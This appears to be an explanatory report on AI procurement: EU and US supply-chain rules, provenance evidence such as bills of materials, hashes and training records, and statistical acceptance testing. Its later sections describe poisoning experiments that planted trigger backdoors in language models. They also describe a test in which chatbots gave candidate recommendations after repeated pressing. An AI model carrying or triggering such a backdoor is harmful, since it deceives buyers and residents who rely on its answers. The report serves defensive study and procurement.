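Article 25 concerns high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many uses in employment, credit and law enforcement. A system that decides who is eligible for benefits would be in this category, but a chatbot that only explains benefit rules probably would not.

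Under the EU's AI Act, a buyer that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes legally responsible for it as though the buyer had made it, and the original supplier must help the buyer comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists what that help includes: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. The supplier owes none of this if it clearly ruled out high-risk use. A city that plans to let an AI office assistant decide benefit claims should therefore check the supplier's terms for such an exclusion before it buys. Otherwise it could have all the legal duties and no right to the information it needs to meet them.

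In the other, a company builds a high-risk system out of parts from other companies. It must make a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or service that sets out the information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Schnurr shows how hard the second duty is to apply in a long supply chain. Suppose a company makes a tool for screening job applicants by adapting a general assistant, which runs on a third company's model. The toolmaker may have no contract with the model's developer, and the developer may not know that the tool exists. Schnurr proposes passing information through existing contracts, so the developer would inform the assistant's supplier, which would inform the toolmaker. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk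 system would have duties under the article. They could refuse to provide information that the toolmaker did not need to meet a specific legal obligation.

There is a good case for these limits. An AI agent may call on a search engine while it is running, and the search company can hardly sign an agreement about a system it doesn't know about. Companies with thousands of customers could also receive many speculative questions. But the limits would weaken the duty where buyers most need it. As Schnurr acknowledges, Article 25 is largely silent on what companies further up the chain owe one another, so the toolmaker would depend on whatever the assistant's supplier had negotiated with the developer. Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they had marketed the product for that use or knowingly accepted it. Schnurr wrote the paper in a personal capacity,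 but Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which it appeared, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow reading.

Article 25 does not help buyers yet. The European Commission's *Article 25*, a page in its guide to the Act, places the article among the high-risk rules, most of which the July amendment postponed. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Until then, buyers who want this information must negotiate for it.

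The Act may also affect suppliers outside its legal reach. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, argue that European customers will pass its requirements on to suppliers through procurement questionnaires, warranties and audit clauses. A credit-scoring company in Nairobi might then have to document its data and testing to keep a European bank as a client, whether or not the Act applies to it directly. Their argument is based on legal analysis and hypothetical business cases in four African countries, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

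### What US agencies must request

The US federal government instead places the duty on the buyer. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) lists the documents agencies must request when they invite bids for a large language model. Vought issued it as memo M-26-04 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and buy. The memo carries out a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires models sold to the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

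Agencies must request four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Leading developers already publish most of this, so the minimum probably changes little for them. It may have more effect on the agency, because staff who would never have thought to look for a model card must now request one, along with information about models built into other software. But the minimum does not cover subcontractors, and a model card may leave out what an integrator added to the model.

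An agency that wants more information may ask about the model's standing instructions, the content its filters block, and the methods and results of bias tests. It may also ask about changes made by a reseller, training done abroad, and modifications made to satisfy another government. Vought wants these requests to stay close to the two principles, so they are a poor way to look for a backdoor or a security weakness. The memo does let agencies use the answers more broadly when comparing bids, if they include the relevant criteria in the invitation to bid.

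To help agencies enforce its requirements, the memo tells them to make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier breaks the rules and refuses to fix the problem. Agencies have less power over a developer that sells through a reseller. Vought concedes that what the reseller can provide depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. He also tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

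Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory instructions to its staff in May. The OMB memo exempts national security systems, and agencies need not apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence. It lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Its purpose is also controversial. Government Executive (2025) reported that some experts worry that rejecting models whose answers conflict with the administration's policies could harm free speech. Requesting bias tests can help an agency find real faults, but also favour suppliers whose models reflect its politics.

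### Relying on a supplier's signature

Six weeks after ordering agencies to collect these documents, Vought withdrew a requirement that suppliers sign a statement about their own security. An attestation is a signed statement that something is true of a system or process, and a self-attestation is one that a supplier makes about itself. The US government had tried self-attestation on a large scale with ordinary software, and the results bear on whether it would work for AI.

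In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, hackers, allegedly Russian, got into federal agencies through a compromised software supplier. After the attack, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in 2022 to obtain a statement from each software producer before using its product. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the producer had to state that it followed certain secure development practices published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, created a common form for these statements.

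This was a much stronger demand than the FactSheet. Every producer had to address the same practices, and agencies could not buy from one that was unable to attest. A company that lied to the government also risked prosecution. But an agency could normally accept a signed attestation without anyone inspecting the company's work.

*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. Vought's main objection was that an "unproven and burdensome" process had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said the process had kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks and had ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may still use the form or require a list of a product's software components,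 but they no longer have to.

Nick Leiserson, a cybersecurity official under President Biden, defended the old policy in CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*. He argued that the government had meant to use its purchasing power to improve software for everybody, and that withdrawing the policy left nothing in its place. He also disputed that the form was burdensome, citing an official estimate that it took three hours and 20 minutes to complete. He said suppliers would have more paperwork than before if each agency now wrote its own form.

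The estimate of three hours and 20 minutes covers only the paperwork, not any changes a company had to make before it could truthfully sign, so it is less decisive than it sounds. Those changes could be expensive, but they were also the purpose of the policy. Vought is right that the benefits were unproven. Neither he nor Leiserson cited evidence on whether the form had reduced break-ins, and there is equally little evidence that separate agency policies will do better. Leiserson has the better argument about bargaining power, because agencies have more of it when they act together. But Vought has a point about fit, since a form that suits a payroll program may miss what matters in a weapons laboratory.

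A similar form for AI would raise a further difficulty, because a developer can't fully predict its model's answers. A software company can attest that it protects its code and checks it for known weaknesses, since it largely controls whether that is true. A promise that a model will behave safely is much harder to keep. It is safer to request statements about what the supplier has done, such as which tests it ran and on which version. These statements still need independent verification if the buyer will rely on them for something important.

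## Checking where a model came from

An integrator can answer every question honestly and still be wrong about the model inside its product. A buyer who wants more than the integrator's word can ask for evidence of which data and code the developer used to train the model, and whether the weights in use today are the ones that training produced. Some of this evidence is easy to produce but weak, and the strongest kinds take so many resources to produce that no leading developer appears to offer them.

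| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Main cost | Offered for leading hosted models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | Somebody has declared these components | Whether the declaration is true and complete | Minutes to generate, longer to document properly | In part, through the developer's published documents |
| Hash and signature on the weights | This file is the one the signer signed | How the signer made it | Reading the file once | Of little use, since the customer never holds the file |
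| Signed training record | These inputs and settings went into this training run | Whether the recorder was honest | Storage, and less freedom for engineers | Apparently not |
| Re-running parts of the training | The recorded steps lead to the recorded weights | The parts nobody re-ran | A share of the original computing bill | Apparently not |
| Mathematical proof of training | The stated data and procedure produced these weights | Whether the procedure was a good one | Far more computing than the training itself | No, researchers are still working on small models |

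Even the strongest of these would not show that the training data was harmless.

### A list of components

An AI bill of materials is most useful after something has gone wrong elsewhere. When attackers corrupted the LiteLLM library in March 2026, a buyer with an up-to-date bill of materials could have searched it for the library's name and version within minutes, instead of having to ask each supplier and wait for an answer.

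However, the list is only a declaration. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAIBOM* that publishers write their own model cards, and that the two main formats for component lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, do not link a named dataset to the weights trained on it in a way a buyer can verify. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* that someone can falsify an unsigned list without detection. They add that tools that generate lists for ordinary software often disagree about the same software.

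Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how much information these lists contain. They began with nearly 3 million public models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets, and kept the 97,940 that had more than 100 downloads. For each one they ran a free generator from the OWASP GenAI Security Project. The generator collects what it can find on the model's page, arranges it in the CycloneDX format, and scores the result out of 100 for completeness.

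The mean score was 54.3, and no list scored above 68.7. Even the mean is inflated, because every list earned 20 points for required fields such as a serial number and the format version. The lists averaged about 6 out of 30 points for the part that covers the model's data, limitations and risks.

| Information | Share of the 97,940 lists that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
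| Training settings | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
| Safety risks | 10% (9.76%) |
| A meaningful description of the model | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |

Some of these gaps come from poor documentation, and others probably come from the tool that generated the lists. Technical limitations appeared in 49 per cent of lists where the model's page gave both a paper and a dataset, compared with 7 per cent where it gave neither. The same tool processed both groups, so most of that difference must come from what the publishers wrote.

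The zeros are harder to believe, because intended use is a standard subject in a model card and it is very unlikely that none of the 97,940 publishers mentioned it. The generator probably failed to find the text or put it somewhere else. The figure for descriptions is also doubtful. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 had more than placeholder text, which the generator may have inserted. Erfan and colleagues accept that the generator's limitations may have influenced which fields appear. They checked 100 lists by hand, but against the generator's own score reports and not the original model cards, so this check could not reveal anything the generator had missed.

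A buyer who finds an empty field should therefore check the model card before blaming the publisher. The study also covers only public models on one website. Closed models from leading developers have no comparable public page to collect data from, so the buyer has to rely on what the developer chooses or is obliged to publish.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to make a second file with the same hash. To sign a model, the developer calculates the hash of its weights and signs it with a private key that only the developer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

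Suppose the city's integrator downloads the weights of an open-weight model, calculates their hash and compares it with the one the developer signed. If the two match, nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it. This check is a good defence against tampering between the developer and the buyer, and it takes little time. Hashing a 2-terabyte file at one gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes.

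The signature gives no information about what happened before the developer signed the model, which may already have been badly trained or poisoned. The check also fails if someone steals the private key, so developers should keep these keys in dedicated security hardware and replace them regularly.

If an open-weight developer doesn't sign its model, the buyer can still specify the exact version. Hugging Face gives every version of a model's repository its own identifier, and a contract can name that identifier instead of the model's marketing name. Both parties can then check later that they meant the same file, though the identifier doesn't show who vouches for it.

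A city that uses a hosted model has a harder problem, because it never receives the weights and can't calculate their hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that hosts regularly compare the model they are serving with a reference hash, ideally through hardware that enforces the check. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, describe two ways in which an outsider could get some assurance:

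- A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran. It is efficient, but the buyer has to trust the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways for information to leak out of it.
- In a statistical check, the provider commits in advance to a fixed set of weights and then, for each answer, to a record of the model's internal calculations. The customer picks a random path through that record and checks it against the committed weights. This adds only milliseconds. It should catch a provider that quietly serves a cheaper model under the advertised name, but it does not yet give full protection against a provider that fabricates the record.

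No leading developer appears to offer ordinary customers either check for its best hosted models. For now, the city has to rely on its own tests and the host's written statement of which version it runs.

### Records made while training runs

To learn how a model's weights were produced, a buyer needs a training record, which is evidence of the data, code and settings used. A developer could write this record afterwards, but an outsider could not tell whether it was accurate. It is better for something other than the developer's staff to make the record during training.

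Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a small training platform that does this. It works as follows:

1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings through a restricted interface. The engineer can't log in to the training machine or run any other code on it.
2. The platform runs a fixed training program in an isolated environment and records the settings, the software and the computing resources.
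3. When training ends, the platform calculates a hash of every input and output, including the data and the finished model.
4. It puts the hashes into a record, signs the record with its own key, and produces a signed AI bill of materials that refers to it.
5. A buyer or auditor checks the signature with the platform's public key, then recalculates the hash of any file to see whether it matches.

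The platform is a neutral observer in that the engineer does not control the recording. If the engineer later claims to have used a different dataset, its hash won't match the one in the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about frontier models, because the researchers used one machine with a consumer graphics chip and lengthened training by passing over the data more times, which does not increase the amount of data to hash. Producing one for a much larger dataset and model would take longer.

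The greater drawback is that the platform accepts only approved programs for a few simple tasks, such as classifying images, because an engineer who could run arbitrary code could also falsify the record. Frontier developers write their own training software and change it often, so they would find this very restrictive. Vandendriessche and colleagues present the platform as a proof of concept that is not ready for production.

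A buyer who accepts a record from this platform also has to trust whoever runs it, and an attacker who broke into the platform or stole its key could sign a false record. A frontier developer controls the systems it trains on, so there is no obvious outsider who could make such a record.

Special hardware might take the outsider's place. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe an existing system, AICert, which uses a security chip to tie the settings, the dataset hashes and the finished weights together in a single proof. It supports fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) inside a predefined software package. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious system that would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. The second processor could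 sign a claim about the training, for example that it used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the signing key. This was a design rather than a product, and they expected early versions to compromise on security.

### How much a developer would have to store

A training record is more useful if the developer also keeps checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at points during training. An auditor can start from one checkpoint, repeat the steps that followed and see whether the result matches the next one. But checkpoints are large. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, meaning a trillion separate weights, and each takes up two bytes:

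1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes per copy.

If training takes a million steps and the developer saves a 2-terabyte copy of the model after each one, it needs 2 million terabytes of storage. If it saves a copy only every thousand steps, it needs 2,000 terabytes. At a hypothetical price of $20 per terabyte per month, the full set would cost $40 million a month to store and the smaller set $40,000.

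These figures are too low for a record that would let somebody re-run the training. Banerjee and Aarne explain that a complete record would also include the random numbers used, the batches of data, and the training software's working values, which can take up several times as much space as the weights. They expect that saving everything at every step would create major storage problems.

Hashes take up far less room than full copies of the weights. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so a million of them would fit in 32 megabytes. A developer could log a hash of the weights at frequent intervals and save a full copy less often. The hashes would not let anyone repeat the training steps between full copies, but they would make it very hard to alter the training history later. Calculating them would slow training somewhat, so the developer would still have to choose how often to do it.

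### Re-running or proving part of the training

With a thousand checkpoints, an auditor can divide training into a thousand segments and re-run a random sample. The developer must sign the hashes of all checkpoints before the auditor chooses the sample. Otherwise, the developer could alter the checkpoints for the chosen segments.

Suppose somebody altered the data or the weights during 10 of the 1,000 segments, so that those 10 do not match the record. If the auditor re-runs 50 segments, each altered one has a 95 per cent chance of being missed. The chance of missing all ten is roughly 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, so the auditor has about a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the auditor re-runs 300 segments, each altered one has a 70 per cent chance of being missed, and the chance of catching at least one rises to about 97 per cent.

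Re-running a sample of segments works well against widespread cheating but poorly against a single brief change. If somebody altered only one segment, re-running 50 gives a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and re-running 300 gives a 30 per cent chance.

Re-running training segments is also expensive. If the original training cost $100 million (an invented figure), re-running 50 segments would cost about $5 million and re-running 300 about $30 million. The auditor would also need access to many suitable chips and to the developer's data and software, which are among the developer's most closely guarded secrets.

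Another difficulty is that honest re-runs don't always give identical results. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips that do thousands of additions at once may do them in a different order each time, and the small differences can build up over a long training run.

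Allen and colleagues describe several remedies. A developer can make the chips add numbers in a fixed order, or calculate with extra precision and log some of the rounding decisions. Both constrain the training and can slow it down. The auditor can instead accept small differences, but must then decide how small they have to be. Research suggests that two models with very similar weights can still behave differently.

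If the developer disputes the auditor's result, a referee can settle the matter by re-running a single step instead of the whole segment. Each side logs a hash after every step, and the referee compares the two logs at the midpoint. If the hashes match there, the disagreement lies in the second half; otherwise it lies in the first. The referee repeats this on the half that contains the disagreement, and in a segment of a thousand steps, about ten comparisons identify the first disputed step. This reduces the computation needed to settle a dispute, but the auditor still has to do the original re-run.

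A mathematical proof would remove the need to re-run any of the training. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer commits to its data and final weights by publishing something like a hash of each. It then proves that the stated procedure, applied to that data, produces those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights, which would address the developer's concerns about secrecy.

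The proof is slow to produce. Even for a single answer from a finished model, it takes orders of magnitude longer than running the model. Training takes far longer than producing an answer and is harder to prove, and the early work that Allen and colleagues survey has not yet moved beyond very small examples. One system, Confidential-PROFITT, can prove that a model's training followed a fairness rule, but it works on decision trees, which are much simpler than language models. A buyer who required proof of training today could not buy a large language model.

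### Why an accurate record can describe a poisoned model

Suppose a developer collects text from the web, and 250 of the documents contain a planted backdoor that nobody notices. The bill of materials correctly names the dataset. The hash of the weights matches the developer's signature, and the training record lists exactly the data used. An auditor who re-runs the training gets the same weights. Every check passes, but the model still has a backdoor, because each check compares the model with its record, and the record includes the harmful documents.

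The number 250 comes from an experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, while 100 were not enough. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. For the largest model in this experiment, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the text.

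The experiment doesn't establish that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, though this is plausible and Banerjee and Aarne read the result as suggesting it. Leading models are much larger than the largest model tested, which had 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also chose a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, partly because they could measure it without further training. A more useful backdoor might need more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, but in a related experiment it gradually weakened when they continued training on clean text.

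In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would reach a model's training data. They simulated adding text to public comments on web pages, without changing any live site, and passed the pages through the kind of filters that developers use. The filters removed about 94 per cent of the planted text that reached them. After also accounting for pages without comments and text that the collection software missed, about 0.13 per cent of attempts succeeded. Across the whole web, that rate would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to one large public training set.

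Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Ordinary post-training weakened the bias, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. This is reassuring, but they measured a general preference, not a backdoor with a trigger. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, although those researchers had not planted them during pre-training. It is therefore still unclear how a model's size affects whether a backdoor survives.

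*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after later training on clean examples of preferred answers. The study examines poisoning at that later stage too, so buyers have good reason to ask about data sources for every stage of training, not only for the original web text.

The most recent results suggest that a buyer is unlikely to notice a backdoor by accident. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracks planted behaviour through several stages of post-training. In its main test, which used ordinary prompts without the trigger, models of every size showed the bad behaviour 0.0 per cent of the time after post-training. In a separate test with the trigger, a model with 600 million parameters still showed it about 1 per cent of the time after the final stage. Buyers need special tests to find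 this kind of hidden behaviour, and these belong with their other testing.

Developers can defend against poisoned data by filtering it, limiting who may change a dataset, and logging each change. They can also add harmless test samples that a working filter should catch, to check whether somebody has tampered with the filter. But filters have to be extremely accurate. One that removed 99 per cent of 25,000 poisoned documents would still let 250 through, and a stricter filter would also throw away a lot of good text. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects some of the subtler kinds of poisoned data.

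Records help more after somebody discovers a problem. If a researcher identifies a poisoned source, a developer with good records can find out which models used it, when and in what form, then warn its customers and retrain without that source. Without such records, the developer may have to guess which models used it. Safronov and colleagues list detecting poisoned data among the uses of their signed records, but the records directly detect only changes made to a dataset after signing. They also caution that "trusted", as they use the word, does not necessarily mean secure.

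### What a buyer can require today

A buyer can reasonably ask for hashes, retained records, an account of the data sources, and access for an independent auditor. Which of these it gets depends on whether the supplier is an integrator or a frontier developer.

For an open-weight model, the contract should name the exact version and its hash, and the integrator should check the hash each time it installs the model. For a hosted model, the buyer can ask the host to log the hash of the weights it serves and keep the log. The buyer can't verify the log on its own, but an auditor could, and a host that has signed the log will find it harder to deny a change later. The host can agree to this without disclosing the weights, because a hash reveals nothing useful about them.

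Nobody can audit a record that the developer has deleted, so the developer should keep at least the final weights, the hashes of the datasets, the training code and settings, the log of who approved the release, and a limited number of checkpoints. It should keep these for as long as the buyer uses the model and for an agreed period afterwards. At the hypothetical price used earlier, storing a thousand checkpoints would cost about half a million dollars a year. That is too much for a developer to spend for one city with a $1 million contract, but the cost doesn't rise with the number of customers, so buyers who negotiate together have some chance of getting the developer to agree.

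The buyer should ask the developer for the main data sources and collection dates, the companies that supplied paid-for data, the filters applied, and the models that generated any synthetic training text. "Publicly available data" is too vague an answer. A developer that refuses to publish all of this could still give the buyer an outline and show the details to an auditor.

The auditor would work under a confidentiality agreement, probably on the developer's premises, and report only whether the records support the developer's claims. It could recalculate a sample of hashes, compare the logs with the datasets, and read the developer's own reports of suspicious data. A government buying a model for defence or intelligence work might be able to have a few segments of the training run repeated. The buyer's audit rights determine who may inspect these records and on what terms.

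Integrators can often do more than frontier developers to make their training easy to check, because they work on a smaller scale. If the city's integrator fine-tunes an open-weight model on 5,000 examples of benefit questions, it can keep every example, sign the dataset and the resulting model, and let an auditor quickly repeat the whole process. These checks would cover the part of the training that the city is paying for directly, though they would not reveal a fault in the original model.

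A buyer with more at stake can also rely less on any one record. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have staff use the models to check each other's work. The same poisoned web page could still be in the training data of more than one model, so the buyer should ask each developer separately about its sources.

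## Testing a model before purchase and after each change

A model with flawless records can still give a resident the wrong deadline, so the buyer also has to test the system itself. An acceptance test is a test that a system must pass before the buyer accepts it or keeps using it. Most buyers can run one without the developer's help, because they only need to send questions and read the answers.

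### Setting the test

The city buying the benefits chatbot should start by listing the outcomes it can't accept, precisely enough that two officers marking the same answer would agree. "Tells an eligible resident not to apply" and "gives a deadline later than the real one" are specific enough, but "inaccurate answers" is too vague. Late and early deadlines need separate pass marks, because a family told a date a week too late can lose its benefits, while a date a week too early is only a nuisance.

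Benefits officers then write questions that could produce those outcomes. Questions from call records, with personal details removed, are the best starting point, because real residents misspell words and leave out facts. Each question needs an agreed answer and a note of the rule behind it. The officers should include some questions that the city's documents can't answer, for which the right response is to refer the resident to a person.

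The city should hold most of these questions back from the supplier. An integrator that sees them can fix each failure one by one, perhaps with good intentions, and the score will rise even if the chatbot is no better at anything else. The city could give the integrator 100 questions to practise on and keep the rest private. It should also keep the private questions off the public web, especially if the chatbot can search it. NIST has begun to offer researchers and developers a similar service. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) says the service measures models on datasets their developers haven't seen, starting with image analysis.

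The city must set the pass marks and scoring rules before anyone sees a result, including which total to divide by and how to count a refusal to answer. New York's technology office and its auditors reached different accuracy figures for the MyCity chatbot partly because they had never agreed on which total to use.

The system under test should be exactly what residents will use, with the same model version, host, standing instructions, documents, filters and settings. The officers should ask each question more than once, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different attempts, as MyCity's did on trash disposal. The result applies only to that configuration, so the city has to test again when part of it changes:

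| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model version or new host | The whole test |
| New standing instructions or filters | The whole test, since a sentence added to fix one answer can alter others |
| New tool, such as access to residents' files | The whole test, plus new cases for what the tool makes possible |
| Updated benefit rules | Every question on those rules and a random sample of the rest |
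| No announced change | A small fixed set every night |

Fifty questions a night are enough for the last row. If the chatbot normally fails 2 per cent of the time, the city will see about one failure a night, and about ten if an unannounced change raises the rate to 20 per cent. A check this small won't reveal a slight decline.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the city asks 300 questions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, each answer would have a 99 per cent chance of being acceptable, and the chance of 300 acceptable answers in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. At any higher failure rate, a clean result would be less likely. The city can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but it can't claim a lower limit with the same confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives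 a quick estimate of this limit.

| Trials | Upper limit after no failures | Upper limit after one failure | Failures a day at the no-failure limit, with 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 10 |

A model with a perfect score on 3,000 test questions could still fail once in every 1,000 requests. That rate would mean 100 failures a day in a national service that handles 100,000 requests a day, and one in a small city that handles 1,000. Whether either number is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does.

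A very strict pass mark can reject acceptable chatbots. A city that allows no failures in 300 questions will usually reject a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, which has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. More questions give a fairer test. With 3,000, the city could allow up to 20 failures and still be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, and the same chatbot would pass about 92 per cent of the time.

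These calculations assume that the trials are independent, and a test can easily break that assumption. An officer might take 30 benefit rules and phrase a question about each in ten ways. The chatbot may then pass or fail all ten versions together, depending on whether it has the rule right. In the worst case the 300 questions contain only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit after a clean result is about 10 per cent, not 1. The limit also applies only to the kind of questions the city asked, so a test in English gives no assurance about answers in Spanish.

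Comparing two versions of a model takes many more trials than most people expect. Suppose the current version fails 2 per cent of the time and the city wants to know whether a replacement has raised this to 3 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants 80 per cent power, meaning that it would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The number of trials needed for each version is approximately:

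(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm risk and power. With only 300 trials per version, the city would detect the rise about one time in eight, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence about whether the rise had occurred. Larger changes take fewer trials to detect, and a rise from 2 to 5 per cent takes just under 600 per version.

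Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. If the replacement newly fails on 1.5 per cent of questions and newly succeeds on 0.5 per cent, the failure rate still rises by one percentage point, but about 1,600 shared questions would be enough to detect it. The city looks only at questions where the two versions' results differ, so the many that both answer correctly add no noise.

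Marking is probably the largest expense. At a minute each, 3,800 answers would take one officer 63 hours to mark. Another language model could mark most of them, but officers should check a sample, including answers it passed. If the marking model wrongly fails 1 per cent of good answers from one version but not the other, the failure rate will appear to rise by about as much as the city is trying to detect.

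### Testing the product people will use

A test of chatbots before the US midterm elections in November 2026 led to a dispute about whether the testers had used the right version of a product. Dewey Square Group, a firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven chatbots voters' questions. NPR covered the study in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how, when and where to vote were inaccurate or outdated, according to a summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The researchers separately found errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, in 5.9 per cent of answers. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT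 one in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, which lets developers' software send text to a model directly, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This is a reasonable concern, because a consumer product contains more than a model. Anthropic said it had recently changed the default instructions on its own website, Claude.ai, to improve answers to people asking for voting advice. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the company added registration deadlines and voting locations from the organisation Democracy Works to ChatGPT. Software that calls a model directly may receive neither those instructions nor that voting information. Burke reported in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate,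 misleading* (2024) that Meta had made a similar objection to an earlier election test.

The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar. That weakens Anthropic's objection considerably, since missing safeguards would have to make a large difference to explain an error rate of one in three. But a small comparison can't rule out a modest difference. Telling a 30 per cent error rate from a 33 per cent one would take about 3,750 answers from each version.

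The API may be the right thing for a city to test. Integrators normally build on it, so residents won't get whatever the developer built into its consumer product. Officials who try a model on the developer's public website before buying may be testing a better system than the one they'll receive.

The choice of questions also affected the measured error rate. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, gives the error rate in the same October study as 5.1 per cent across all voter questions, little more than a third of the rate for voting logistics. A supplier could truthfully quote the lower figure to a city that cared only about deadlines.

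NPR also ran its own smaller test, which shows why some test cases need several turns. It asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all five declined. Reporters then said the user was in a hurry, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Google's Gemini had listed candidates who fitted the preferences of an invented liberal or conservative voter. A test that stopped after one question would have recorded five correct refusals. The city's officers should likewise press the benefits chatbot, for example by insisting on a yes or no about eligibility after it has properly declined to give one.

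### Backdoors that tests can't find

The statistics above describe failures that occur by chance in ordinary use. A backdoor is different because an attacker chooses its trigger, can choose one that no tester would think of, and needs to send it only once. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 32 years.

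A buyer can still test for guessable triggers. It could write test prompts in the languages its residents speak, include its own name, the names of its officials and future dates, and check whether the answers change for no good reason. It can also limit the damage by restricting what the system can do, for example by denying a chatbot access to residents' files so that no trigger phrase can make it leak them.

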